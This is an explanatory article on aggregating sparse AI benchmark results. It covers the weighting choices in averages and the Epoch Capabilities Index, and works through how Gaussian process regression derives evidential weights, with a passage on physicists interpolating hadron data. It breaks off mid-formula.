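# Combining sparse AI benchmark results with Gaussian processes: can calibrated uncertainty replace hand-set weights?

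## Benchmark tables and the weights used to combine them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and independent testers and leaderboards publish their own. Anyone who wants to know which of two models is stronger, or how fast the field is moving, has to combine scores that different people produced in different ways. Every method of combining them gives some results more weight than others, and a person usually sets those weights by hand, sometimes without noticing.

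Hadron physicists, who study particles such as the proton, have a similar problem with measurements from different experiments. In 2025 a group of them interpolated the data with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian) so that nobody had to decide how much each experiment should count. We don't yet know whether this approach would work for AI benchmarks. No published work appears to have tried the full method on benchmark results from several labs, so most of the evidence comes from related methods and from examining the method's assumptions.

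### What is in a score table

A table of benchmark scores, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns, is mostly empty. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) crawled developers' announcements and public leaderboards and found scores covering 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of the 59,408 possible cells (7.6%) had a score. They merged near-duplicate rows and columns, then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the cells filled. Stricter cut-offs raise that figure to almost 48% but leave only 41 models. The gaps are also not random, because the scores are heavily concentrated among popular models on popular benchmarks.

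The scores in the filled cells can also be unreliable. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, tested the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to a difference in setting, meaning how the test was run: the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the grading software and the benchmark version. But testers often don't report the prompt and other details, so outsiders can't trace the gap to its cause. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, randomness in a model's output can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and different test software can move it by more than 5. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in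 Epoch's runs, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because the strict grading gave no credit for answers in the wrong format.

Each cell in a benchmark table needs a single score before any averaging starts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose it by a fixed order of preference: the developer's release post, then its system card (the document describing a model's tests and safety), its technical report, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and finally the leaderboards. Epoch's index takes the highest score across settings. Both rules are implicit weights. The preference order gives one source full weight and the others none, and it puts the developer's announcement first even though, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn, developers' figures may be optimistic. Taking the highest score favours models tested in more settings, since the best of ten noisy results tends to beat the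 best of two.

### Averages, fixed weights and ranks

The arithmetic mean is the usual way to turn a row of scores into one number. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes it as the prevailing approach and points out that a few outlier tasks can dominate it. Giving each column equal weight is a choice, even if it doesn't seem like one, because somebody decided what counts as a column. In an invented example, one model scores 80% on a coding test and 50% in mathematics, for an average of 65, while another scores 60% and 72%, for an average of 66. Adding a second coding test that is nearly a copy of the first changes the averages to 70 and 64. The first model now leads because coding counts twice, although nobody has learned anything new about either model.

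A benchmark's influence on the combined ranking also depends on how widely its scores vary. If every model scores between 94% and 97% on one benchmark and between 10% and 70% on another, the second will determine nearly the whole ranking, whatever the nominal weights.

In *Average Column*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the user DaytonaPhil called the average on the site's Open LLM Leaderboard statistically invalid and asked for its removal. The leaderboard's staff replied that the datasets did differ in size, but that they wanted each task to count as one block, and closed the discussion. Their reply is reasonable, but it is a judgment about what the leaderboard should measure, which no statistical test could have settled.

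Other publishers state their weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index. A near-copy of a coding test would share coding's 25%, so it wouldn't give coding more weight relative to the other categories, but the weighting still depends on where the company draws the category boundaries. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations. A set of 91 office tasks makes up 15% of the index and a set of 1,000 exam-style questions makes up 10%, so one office task counts about sixteen times as much as one question. Smaller choices, such as how scores are scaled, also affect the index. The office tasks produce an Elo rating (a scale from chess, computed here from head-to-head comparisons), which the company converts to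 a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 0.75 points on the 100-point index, and would be worth twice as much if the company divided by 1,000.

Sometimes an average makes no sense because the columns use different units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models that pick up a task from examples, uses both measures of overlap between image regions and measures of pixel error. It therefore ranks the models separately on each metric and averages the ranks. This removes the units but also discards the size of each lead, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts the same as a lead of thirty points.

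The Borda count and mean win rate are closely related to average rank. The Borda count gives a model one point for every rival it beats on a benchmark and adds up the points. Mean win rate is the average share of rivals beaten. On a full table without ties, all three methods put the models in the same order. On a sparse table their results are harder to interpret, because two models may have been ranked against quite different sets of opponents.

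The rule used to combine scores affects how much a few columns can raise a model's overall rank. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many test sets a developer would have to include in training to take first place overall, assuming that training on a test set puts the model first on it. For BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models on the leaderboard, the median was 13 tasks under the plain average and 22 under mean win rate. Large margins on some tasks can make up for losses on others in an average, but not in a count of wins.

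### Evidential weight and value weight

"Weight" has two meanings here. One is evidential weight, which is how much a measurement moves an estimate. Suppose a cook weighs a bag of flour on a digital scale that is typically off by 1 gram and on a spring scale that is typically off by 10. If the errors are independent and neither scale is biased, the best estimate gives the digital reading 100 times as much weight as the spring reading, because each reading's weight is proportional to one over the square of its error. This ratio depends only on the errors, not on which scale the cook prefers.

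A value weight is how much someone chooses to make a skill or benchmark count in an overall score. More precise measurement does not determine this weight. A family looking for a flat can know the exact rent and commute time for each option and still have to decide how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth.

Calibrated uncertainty can therefore replace hand-set evidential weights if the statistical model's assumptions hold, which is an empirical question. It cannot replace value weights, because a table of scores contains no information about what its reader wants. Most rules in use do not clearly separate the two. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's order of preference among sources is largely a stand-in for evidential weight. The 15% for office tasks is largely a value weight, because Artificial Analysis would still have to choose a number even if it could measure those tasks without error.

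Some scores on a benchmark are much stronger evidence of a model's capability than others. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, determines a model's general capability to within 0.75 points on Epoch's scale. A score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points, because on a nearly exhausted test a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. The 4-point figure is rough because the toy model assumes constant noise, which according to the post is a poor assumption at the extremes. Weighting by inverse variance would give the 50% score about 28 times the weight of the 95% score, while a plain average would weight them equally.

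### An index fitted to the data

Some indices estimate capability from the scores with a statistical model, which lets them compare models that never sat the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

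The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% far above that point and towards 0% far below it, and the slope sets how quickly it rises in between. The form comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues use whole-benchmark scores instead of answers to single questions, because many benchmarks have no more detailed published results.

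Their data came from Epoch's collection, partly Epoch's own runs and partly results from elsewhere. They kept models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which gave them 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the cells. They then looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores as small as possible, with a small penalty (strength 0.1) on large parameter values. Epoch used the same kind of fit for its public index at first. The loss, as it appears in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is

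$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\text{predicted}_n-\text{observed}_n)^2+\frac{0.1}{M+2B-2}\Big(\sum_{b}(\alpha_b^2+D_b^2)+\sum_m C_m^2\Big),$$

for $N$ scores, $M$ models and $B$ benchmarks.

The "$-2$" is there because the scores cannot determine the zero point or the scale of capability and difficulty. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference $C_m - D_b$ enters the model. Halving every slope while doubling every capability and difficulty also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the zero point and scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. A capability of 1 then means an expected score of 73% on WinoGrande. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The estimates changed very little when they used other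 benchmarks as the reference.

The index has no hand-set benchmark weights, and the fit holds up in some respects. Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, against 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the refits fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But the loss still involves choices about weighting. Each score enters the first sum once, with the same penalty for a given miss, whether it rests on a few dozen tasks or on the roughly 16,000 questions of the general-knowledge test MMLU. Arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty also effectively doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues point out, and the plain average has the same defect.

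Ho and colleagues drew the paper's error bars by shifting one model's capability until the loss rose by 5% and using the size of that shift as the bar. This measures how sharply the data constrain the estimate, but it does not give an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value, because the bar's width also depends on the size of the table. The total loss grows as the table grows, so 5% of it grows too. Adding a few hundred scores for other models therefore widens the first model's bar, although the evidence about that model is no worse than before.

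### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

Epoch publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one that uses the same sigmoid. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with scores from Epoch's own runs, outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Before fitting, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero. Where it knows that some questions are faulty, it also sets the best achievable score to one. This second correction can be large, since 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's lower tiers contained errors.

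Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme ones. The rule is meant to avoid very uncertain estimates, which is sensible for a public chart. But it also gives the excluded models' scores a hand-set weight of zero, whereas a Bayesian analysis could in principle include a model with one score and report a very wide interval.

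The larger change is in how the index treats noise. It now assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, around each expected score $\mu$, with standard deviation $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The noise is greatest for mid-range scores and shrinks towards either end. The fit estimates a separate $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark, so results from an erratic benchmark affect the estimates less without anyone lowering its weight by hand. Each model gets a probability distribution, which Epoch summarises by its mean and a 90% credible interval, running from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Unlike the 5% bars, these intervals are probability statements, though their reliability depends on the statistical model. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no uncertainty and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

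The index has a noise parameter for each benchmark but none for the source of a score. If one developer's figures are all five points too high, no term in the index can account for the shared error. Epoch relies on mixing in its own results and independent ones to limit the effect.

Epoch also chooses the benchmarks, and its selection changes. In one week of summer 2026, Epoch announced 13 additions to the benchmarks it tracks, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that seven of the latest feed the index. Cybersecurity is almost absent from the general index, so hacking skill has almost no value weight in the headline number. Epoch publishes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 benchmarks. When it launched the index, Epoch AI said it planned to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks, "in case you disagree with our choices."

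### The claim under test

The ECI partly removes the need to set weights by hand. A Gaussian process could reduce that need further by also learning which results are informative about which others, and how strongly.

1. The sources measure one common quantity, so that when two of them disagree about a model on a benchmark, the disagreement is error around a single true value.
2. A kernel, a function giving how strongly the values at two points should vary together, describes how scores vary together across models and benchmarks.
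3. The noise model, which covers how and why a reported score differs from the quantity of interest, is right.
4. The data can fix the hyperparameters, the numbers that set the kernel and the noise model.
5. Calibration holds on real cases: 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time.
6. So no weight need be set by hand.

There is already reason to doubt Premise 1. If Anthropic and Epoch gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different prompts, 65% and 55% may both be correct measurements of different things, and averaging them will not give a single true value. Capability may not be a single quantity either. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability number underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and overpredicted several Claude models' scores on GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images.

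Premise 5 is the one anyone can check directly, by hiding known scores and counting how often the intervals contain them. A method could pass this test with a slightly wrong kernel or fail it with a plausible one. Premises 2 to 4 matter mostly as reasons to expect a method to pass in cases nobody has checked, such as a model stronger than any in the table.

Even if all five premises are true, claim 6 follows only for evidential weight. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Both scores can be correct and have calibrated intervals, but a buyer still has to decide which one to look at.

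## How a Gaussian process turns measurements into weights

Suppose an AI model has a score on benchmark A but has not been run on another benchmark, the target. Both are on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average across models and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Without the score on A, the best guess for the target is 0, with a variance of 1. Now suppose that true performance on A and on the target correlate 0.8 across models, and that a reported score on A contains random noise with a variance of 0.1. If the model scores 1 on A, the estimate for the target is 0.8/1.1 = 0.73. Multiplying by 0.8 moves the estimate towards the average because the two benchmarks only partly agree. Dividing by 1.1, the total variance of reported scores (1 for real differences between models plus 0.1 for noise), moves it slightly further because high scores are partly luck. The variance falls from 1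 to 1 − 0.8²/1.1 = 0.42.

Gaussian process (GP) regression extends this calculation to any number of measurements. With more than one, the weights also depend on how much the measurements repeat each other, which is hard to judge by eye.

### From a joint distribution to a prediction

Because the values in a GP are jointly Gaussian, the scores that people have measured and a value that nobody has measured can go into the same distribution. Following Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, with slightly more general noise, it is

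$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{y}\\ f_*\end{bmatrix}\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{0},\begin{bmatrix}K+\Sigma & \mathbf{k}_*\\ \mathbf{k}_*^{\top} & k_{**}\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The symbols are:

- $\mathbf{y}$, the list of the $n$ measured scores;
- $f_*$, the unknown true value at the target;
- $K$, an $n\times n$ matrix of the covariances between the true values behind the measured scores;
- $\Sigma$, an $n\times n$ matrix for the noise, with each score's noise variance on the diagonal and any errors that two scores share off the diagonal;
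- $\mathbf{k}_*$, the list of covariances between the target and each of the $n$ measured quantities (the superscript $\top$ turns this column of numbers into a row);
- $k_{**}$, the variance of the target before any data.

The $\mathbf{0}$ means that every value has a prior mean of zero. In practice, an analyst subtracts an average from the scores first and adds it back at the end.

The next step is to condition on the data, that is, to keep only the part of this distribution that agrees with the observed scores. Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing it as drawing many random functions and throwing away those that miss the data. For Gaussians nobody has to do the drawing, because the answer has an exact formula. The posterior (the distribution after taking the data into account) is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

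$$\mu_*=\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad v_*=k_{**}-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The variance starts at its prior value and drops more the more informative the measurements are about the target. It describes uncertainty about the true value $f_*$. An interval for the next *reported* score on the target also has to include that score's noise variance. Calibration checks need this wider interval because the hidden scores they use are noisy.

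Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses the same formula for the mean on real tables of benchmark scores. He estimates the correlations between benchmarks from already tested models and, in place of $\Sigma$, puts a small constant, 0.01, on the diagonal. Statistical tests reject a Gaussian distribution for most of the benchmarks in his data. If the means and covariances are right, the formula still gives the smallest expected squared error of any linear predictor, whatever the distribution. However, the usual 90% interval, 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, does assume a Gaussian distribution.

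### The kernel and its length scale

Somebody has to fill in $K$, $\mathbf{k}_*$ and $k_{**}$. A GP does it with its kernel. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the squared exponential:

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')=\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\sum_{d}\frac{(x_d-x'_d)^2}{2\ell_d^2}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the two points, $x_d$ is the $d$-th coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$, $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance, and $\ell_d$ is the length scale for that coordinate. The hadron-physics paper, *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (Ferguson, Ireland and McKinnon, 2025), uses this kernel with $\sigma_f^2=1$, and its coordinates are energy and scattering angle. Benchmarks have no obvious coordinates of that kind, so the distances or correlations in their kernel must come from somewhere else.

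Two points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. The correlation of 0.8 between A and the target corresponds to a distance of about two-thirds of a length scale.

The longer the length scale, the farther each measurement's influence extends. If two points are one unit apart and the length scale is 0.3, their correlation is 0.004, so a measurement at one gives almost no information about the other. With a length scale of 3, the correlation rises to 0.95, and measurements at the two points are nearly interchangeable.

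Rasmussen and Williams tested the effect of a wrong length scale on data generated from a GP with a length scale of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 0.3 and fitted the other hyperparameters to the data, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005, so the curve bent sharply to pass through every point, and the error bars grew quickly in the gaps. When they fixed the length scale at 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the curve varied slowly, leaving most of the variation to be explained as noise. The choice of length scale therefore changes how much of the difference between two nearby measurements the GP treats as real.

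Far from all the data, the covariances in $\mathbf{k}_*$ go to zero and the prediction returns to the prior mean and variance. Gramacy points out in the chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* that the variance therefore stops growing with distance, unlike that of a fitted straight line. The prediction won't reach absurd values, but it no longer depends on the measurements.

### What sets a weight

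The formula for the mean is a weighted sum of the measured scores:

$$\mu_*=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i,\qquad \mathbf{w}=(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

These $w_i$ are the evidential weights that a person would otherwise set by hand. They solve $(K+\Sigma)\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{k}_*$, which is the second equation rearranged. Each row sets the weighted sum's covariance with one measurement equal to the target's covariance with that measurement.

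Add a benchmark C to the opening example. C correlates 0.6 with the target and 0.5 with A, and its noise variance is also 0.1. The two lines are

$$1.1\,w_A+0.5\,w_C=0.8,\qquad 0.5\,w_A+1.1\,w_C=0.6,$$

which give $w_A=0.60$ and $w_C=0.27$. The posterior variance is $1-(0.8\times0.60+0.6\times0.27)=0.354$. A model that scores 1 on A and 0.5 on C gets an estimate of 0.74 for the target. The weights add up to 0.87 and not to 1, because the remaining 0.13 falls on the prior mean, which is zero here.

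The weights depend on closeness to the target through $\mathbf{k}_*$. A gets more weight than C because it correlates more strongly with the target. With an RBF kernel and plenty of data, the weights are largest near the target and shrink with distance. Sollich and Williams derive this pattern in *Understanding Gaussian Process Regression Using the Equivalent Kernel* and find that it narrows as data become denser, though very slowly for this kernel.

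Measurement noise affects the weights through $\Sigma$. If A's noise variance were 0.5 instead of 0.1, its weight would fall from 0.60 to 0.41 and C's would rise from 0.27 to 0.36. C would gain weight because A had become less reliable, even though C itself was unchanged. In an illustration with 50 data points along a line, Rasmussen and Williams raise the noise variance from 0.1 to 10, and the weights spread over a much wider stretch of data, because averaging more readings helps when each one is unreliable.

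The off-diagonal entries of $K$ account for overlap between measurements, which simpler schemes tend to miss. Mining engineers, who call GP regression kriging, met this problem early because they drill more holes where the ore looks promising, and those holes then give partly redundant information. *Kriging Interpolation* (Goovaerts, 2019) gives an example with five sampled locations around a target. Two are equally far from the target, but one gets less weight because it has a close neighbour whose value has a covariance of 0.85 with its own. Inverse-distance weighting, an older method, would give the two equal weight.

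A weight can be negative. When Goovaerts moves the neighbour between the target and the clustered point, the clustered point's weight drops below zero. In the benchmark example, C gets a negative weight if its correlation with the target falls below 0.36 while its correlation with A stays at 0.5. C is then more informative about the part of A that is unrelated to the target than about the target itself, so subtracting a little of C removes some of that unrelated part from the estimate.

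Shared errors have the same effect. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, combine two measurements of one physical quantity, 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8, whose errors correlate 0.875. The best linear combination gives them weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and someone setting weights by hand would be unlikely to choose −0.5. The result, 98, is below both readings because the errors usually go in the same direction and the second is usually about twice as large, so when the second reading is higher, both are probably too high. According to *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), the less precise of two measurements gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 4/8 = 0.5.

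### Adding a near-duplicate benchmark

Now add a third benchmark, B, which is nearly a copy of A. It correlates 0.8 with the target and 0.5 with C, just as A does, and it correlates 0.95 with A. Its noise variance is again 0.1, and the noise is independent of A's. The equations become

$$\begin{bmatrix}1.1&0.95&0.5\\0.95&1.1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1.1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}w_A\\w_B\\w_C\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.8\\0.8\\0.6\end{bmatrix}.$$

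The table gives the solution, along with the results for smaller sets of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks measured | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | – | – | 0.418 |
| A and B | 0.39 | 0.39 | – | 0.376 |
| A and C | 0.60 | – | 0.27 | 0.354 |
| A, B and C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.324 |

When B is added, it shares A's weight instead of doubling it. A alone had a weight of 0.60, and A and B together have 0.66. The small increase is justified because two independent readings of nearly the same thing average out some of the noise. C's weight hardly changes, whereas a plain average would have double-counted the skill that A and B both measure.

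A correlation of 0.95 is realistic. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge across academic subjects) across 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard counted them as two of the six benchmarks in its average. Other pairs were much less correlated. For example, the correlation between a test of following instructions and one of multi-step reasoning was 0.32.

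The table also shows that a benchmark with a larger weight can add less information. When all three benchmarks are included, B has more weight than C (0.33 against 0.25), but dropping B raises the variance only to 0.354, while dropping C raises it to 0.376. C is a weaker predictor than B on its own but adds more when combined with A. This is why Valassi and Chierici object to physicists judging an experiment's importance by its coefficient in the average. The coefficient measures how far the estimate moves when that one score changes, so how much the score adds to what we know has to be calculated separately.

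In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) handle duplicates without a GP. They convert each benchmark's written description into a vector, add up its similarity to every benchmark in the pool (itself included), and set its weight to one over that sum. Two benchmarks with identical descriptions that resemble no others each get half the weight of a unique benchmark. When Lin and Lin added several copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under this rule, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. However, the rule predicted hidden results no better than equal weights did.

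The rule still contains hand-set parts. Lin and Lin set how similar two descriptions must be to count as neighbours, using a quarter of the median distance between descriptions. They also found that one fixed weight per benchmark works badly when tables are sparse. If a model has a score on only one of two near-duplicate benchmarks, that skill gets only half its intended weight. They therefore recompute the weights for each model from the benchmarks it has scores on. A GP does this automatically because its equations contain only the measurements that exist. For a model with scores on B and C but not A, B gets the full 0.60.

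Copied scores can make the variance too low when several sources are merged. Two similar benchmark results may be separate measurements, or a leaderboard may have copied a developer's number, and the kernel can't distinguish these cases. If A's score appears twice and $\Sigma$ records that both entries contain the same error, the two together get a total weight of 0.60 and the variance stays at 0.354. If $\Sigma$ treats the errors as independent, the variance falls to 0.335, even though the copy adds no information. The effect is modest here, but it grows with every further copy.

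### Contradictory scores do not widen the interval

The observed scores $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance, so with the kernel and the noise fixed, the width of the interval depends only on which measurements exist, not on their values.

Suppose a model scores 0 on A, B and C. The estimate for the target is 0, with a variance of 0.324. Now suppose the model instead scores +1 on A, −1 on B and 0 on C. A and B are assumed to be near-copies, so a gap that large should occur in only about one in 4,000 models, and either one of the scores or the assumed correlation is probably wrong. But the posterior is the same as before. The estimate is still 0, because A and B have equal weights, and the variance is still 0.324. If B is added after A and C, the variance falls from 0.354 to 0.324 even though B's score is inconsistent with A's, because an extra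 measurement can never raise the variance in a GP with Gaussian noise and fixed hyperparameters.

Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI reported 55%. If both figures had the same noise variance, they would lead to the same estimate and interval as two reports of 60%.

Goovaerts calls this a limitation, since a prediction from five readings between 1 and 1,000 should be much less reliable than one from five readings between 1 and 10. In an email to a geostatistics mailing list, Goovaerts (1998), *Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, he complained that people misuse the kriging variance as a measure of reliability. He wrote that it mostly shows that you should take more samples where you have few, which you can work out without geostatistics.

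*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind method for evaluating AI models with fewer test questions, uses a GP to choose the questions that will reduce the variance most. Because that choice doesn't depend on the answers, it can plan a whole batch in advance and run it in parallel.

There are ways to make the interval respond. The obvious one is to re-estimate the hyperparameters, since contradictory data will usually push the fitted noise up. Another is to replace the Gaussian process with a Student-t process, which has heavier tails. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, show that for the same kernel the mean stays as it was, while the variance becomes

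$$v_*^{\text{t}}=\frac{\nu+\beta-2}{\nu+n-2}\,v_*,\qquad \beta=\mathbf{y}^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

The parameter $\nu$, which must be above 2, sets how heavy the tails are, and the model approaches the GP as $\nu$ grows. $\beta$ measures how surprising the data are, and its expected value is $n$. The formula here treats noise as part of the covariance. With $\nu=5$, the variance shrinks from 0.324 to 0.16 for the three scores of 0, where $\beta=0$, and grows to 0.88 for the contradictory scores, where $\beta=13.3$.

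I doubt that this would help much with a large benchmark table, because one factor multiplies every variance in it.

Adding the same contradictory pair to a table of 1,000 otherwise ordinary scores raises every variance by about 1%, including those for models unrelated to the pair. Goovaerts mentions a more local correction, which rescales the variance to match the spread of the data around each target. This changes only the error bars, not the weights or the estimates.

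### Assumptions in place of hand-set weights

The weights 0.33, 0.33 and 0.25 in the example are calculated from the correlations in $K$ and $\mathbf{k}_*$ and the noise variances in $\Sigma$, not set by hand. Those correlations and variances must themselves be chosen or estimated, and if they are wrong, the weights and intervals are wrong too.

Suppose the true correlation between A and B is 0.95, but the analyst enters 0.5 and gets everything else right. The weights become 0.46, 0.46 and 0.13, and the formula gives a variance of 0.187. The actual average squared error of this estimate is 0.378, about twice as large. Using A and C alone gives 0.354, so the analyst would have done better by leaving B out. The nominal 90% intervals would contain the true value about 75% of the time.

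Assuming a high correlation to be safe doesn't always work either. In Valassi and Chierici's example, raising the assumed correlation between the errors from 0.875 to 0.95 cuts the stated uncertainty from 3.2 to 2.3. They warn that physicists who assume fully correlated errors to be cautious may instead understate their uncertainty.

Estimating the correlations from data avoids guessing them, but the estimates can still be wrong. Smola notes that inverting the matrix amplifies any errors in them, especially when few models have scores on both benchmarks. The estimated correlation can also depend on which models are in the table. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and the multi-step reasoning test across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. A good mathematics score would raise the estimate for reasoning under the first correlation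 and lower it under the second.

A GP therefore replaces hand-set weights with assumptions about $K$ and $\Sigma$. This is an improvement because claims about how strongly two benchmarks correlate, or how noisy a score is, are easier to test against data than a claim that one source should count double.

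## How physicists used Gaussian processes to avoid weighting experiments by hand

Hadron physicists learn about the proton partly from its resonances, which are short-lived excited states. They fire photons or other particles at protons and record what comes out at each energy and angle. Some experiments measure how often a reaction happens (its cross section), and others measure how the outcome depends on the particles' spins (polarisation observables). Theorists then fit one model to all the measurements by minimising a weighted sum of squared misses:

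$$\chi^2=\sum_{d}w_d\sum_{i\in d}\left(\frac{y_i-m_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is a measurement in data set $d$, $\sigma_i$ is its error, $m_i$ is the model's prediction, and $w_d$ is the weight someone has given the whole set.

The data sets differ greatly in size. Schneider, Rönchen and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled-channel contributions to the GDH sum rule from the Jülich-Bonn approach*, fitted 73,171 data points. One cross section supplied 18,721 of them, while four polarisation observables of another reaction had 21 points each. With equal weights, the small sets would have little effect on the fit, so Schneider and colleagues weighted some sets more heavily, a practice they call typical for such analyses. Five newly added sets got weights between 60 and 130. A weight of 100 has the same effect as making every error bar in the set ten times smaller.

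Physicists may choose these weights by eye. Anisovich, Klempt and colleagues (2009), in *Photoproduction of pions and properties of baryon resonances*, raised the weight of a new data set when the fit looked unacceptable, or lowered it until the first discrepancies appeared. They also gave one experiment more weight than a more precise one because it carried important information about spin.

A fit without weights can still favor some data over others. According to *Nucleon resonances within a dynamical coupled-channels model* (2013), two observables had a large influence on the fitted parameters because they had many more data points than the rest. A capability index that counts every benchmark score once likewise gives more influence to benchmarks with more scores.

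### Replacing the measurements with a fitted surface

In May 2025, Ferguson and colleagues proposed fitting a Gaussian process (GP) to each observable and giving theorists its predictions instead of the original measurements. The GP provides a value and an error bar at any energy and angle within the measured range, so every observable can have the same density of points. They argue that this removes the need for arbitrary weights to compensate for some observables having more measurements than others. The code's README, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *gaussian-process*, gives the May 2025 preprint as the citation and doesn't mention a journal version.

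The GP uses an RBF kernel with its variance fixed at 1, which suits polarisation observables because they lie between −1 and 1. The noise matrix has each measurement's squared error on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This leaves only two length scales to find, one for energy and one for angle.

The prior mean is zero, which pulls predictions toward zero in gaps between data. If two exact readings of 0.8 lie two length scales from the target, one on each side, the GP predicts 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Ferguson, in *Gaussian Process*, slides for an April 2025 talk, writes that a zero mean simplifies the mathematics without affecting the prediction, which is nearly true where data are dense. Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes*, tested GPs on three problems in nuclear physics and concluded that the choice of prior,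 especially the mean function, is key to good calibration.

The method for choosing length scales changed during the project. In an earlier talk with the same title, *Gaussian Process* (June 2024), Ferguson set the length scale to the average spacing between neighbouring measurements. Two points that far apart then always have a correlation of 0.61, however smooth or jagged the physical quantity is. The usual alternative is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data given the hyperparameters, but Ferguson and colleagues found that this gave unrealistically short length scales on sparse data.

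They therefore designed a loss based on coverage:

$$L(\boldsymbol{\ell})=\sum_{0<c\le 3}\big|M(c,\boldsymbol{\ell})-P(c)\big|.$$

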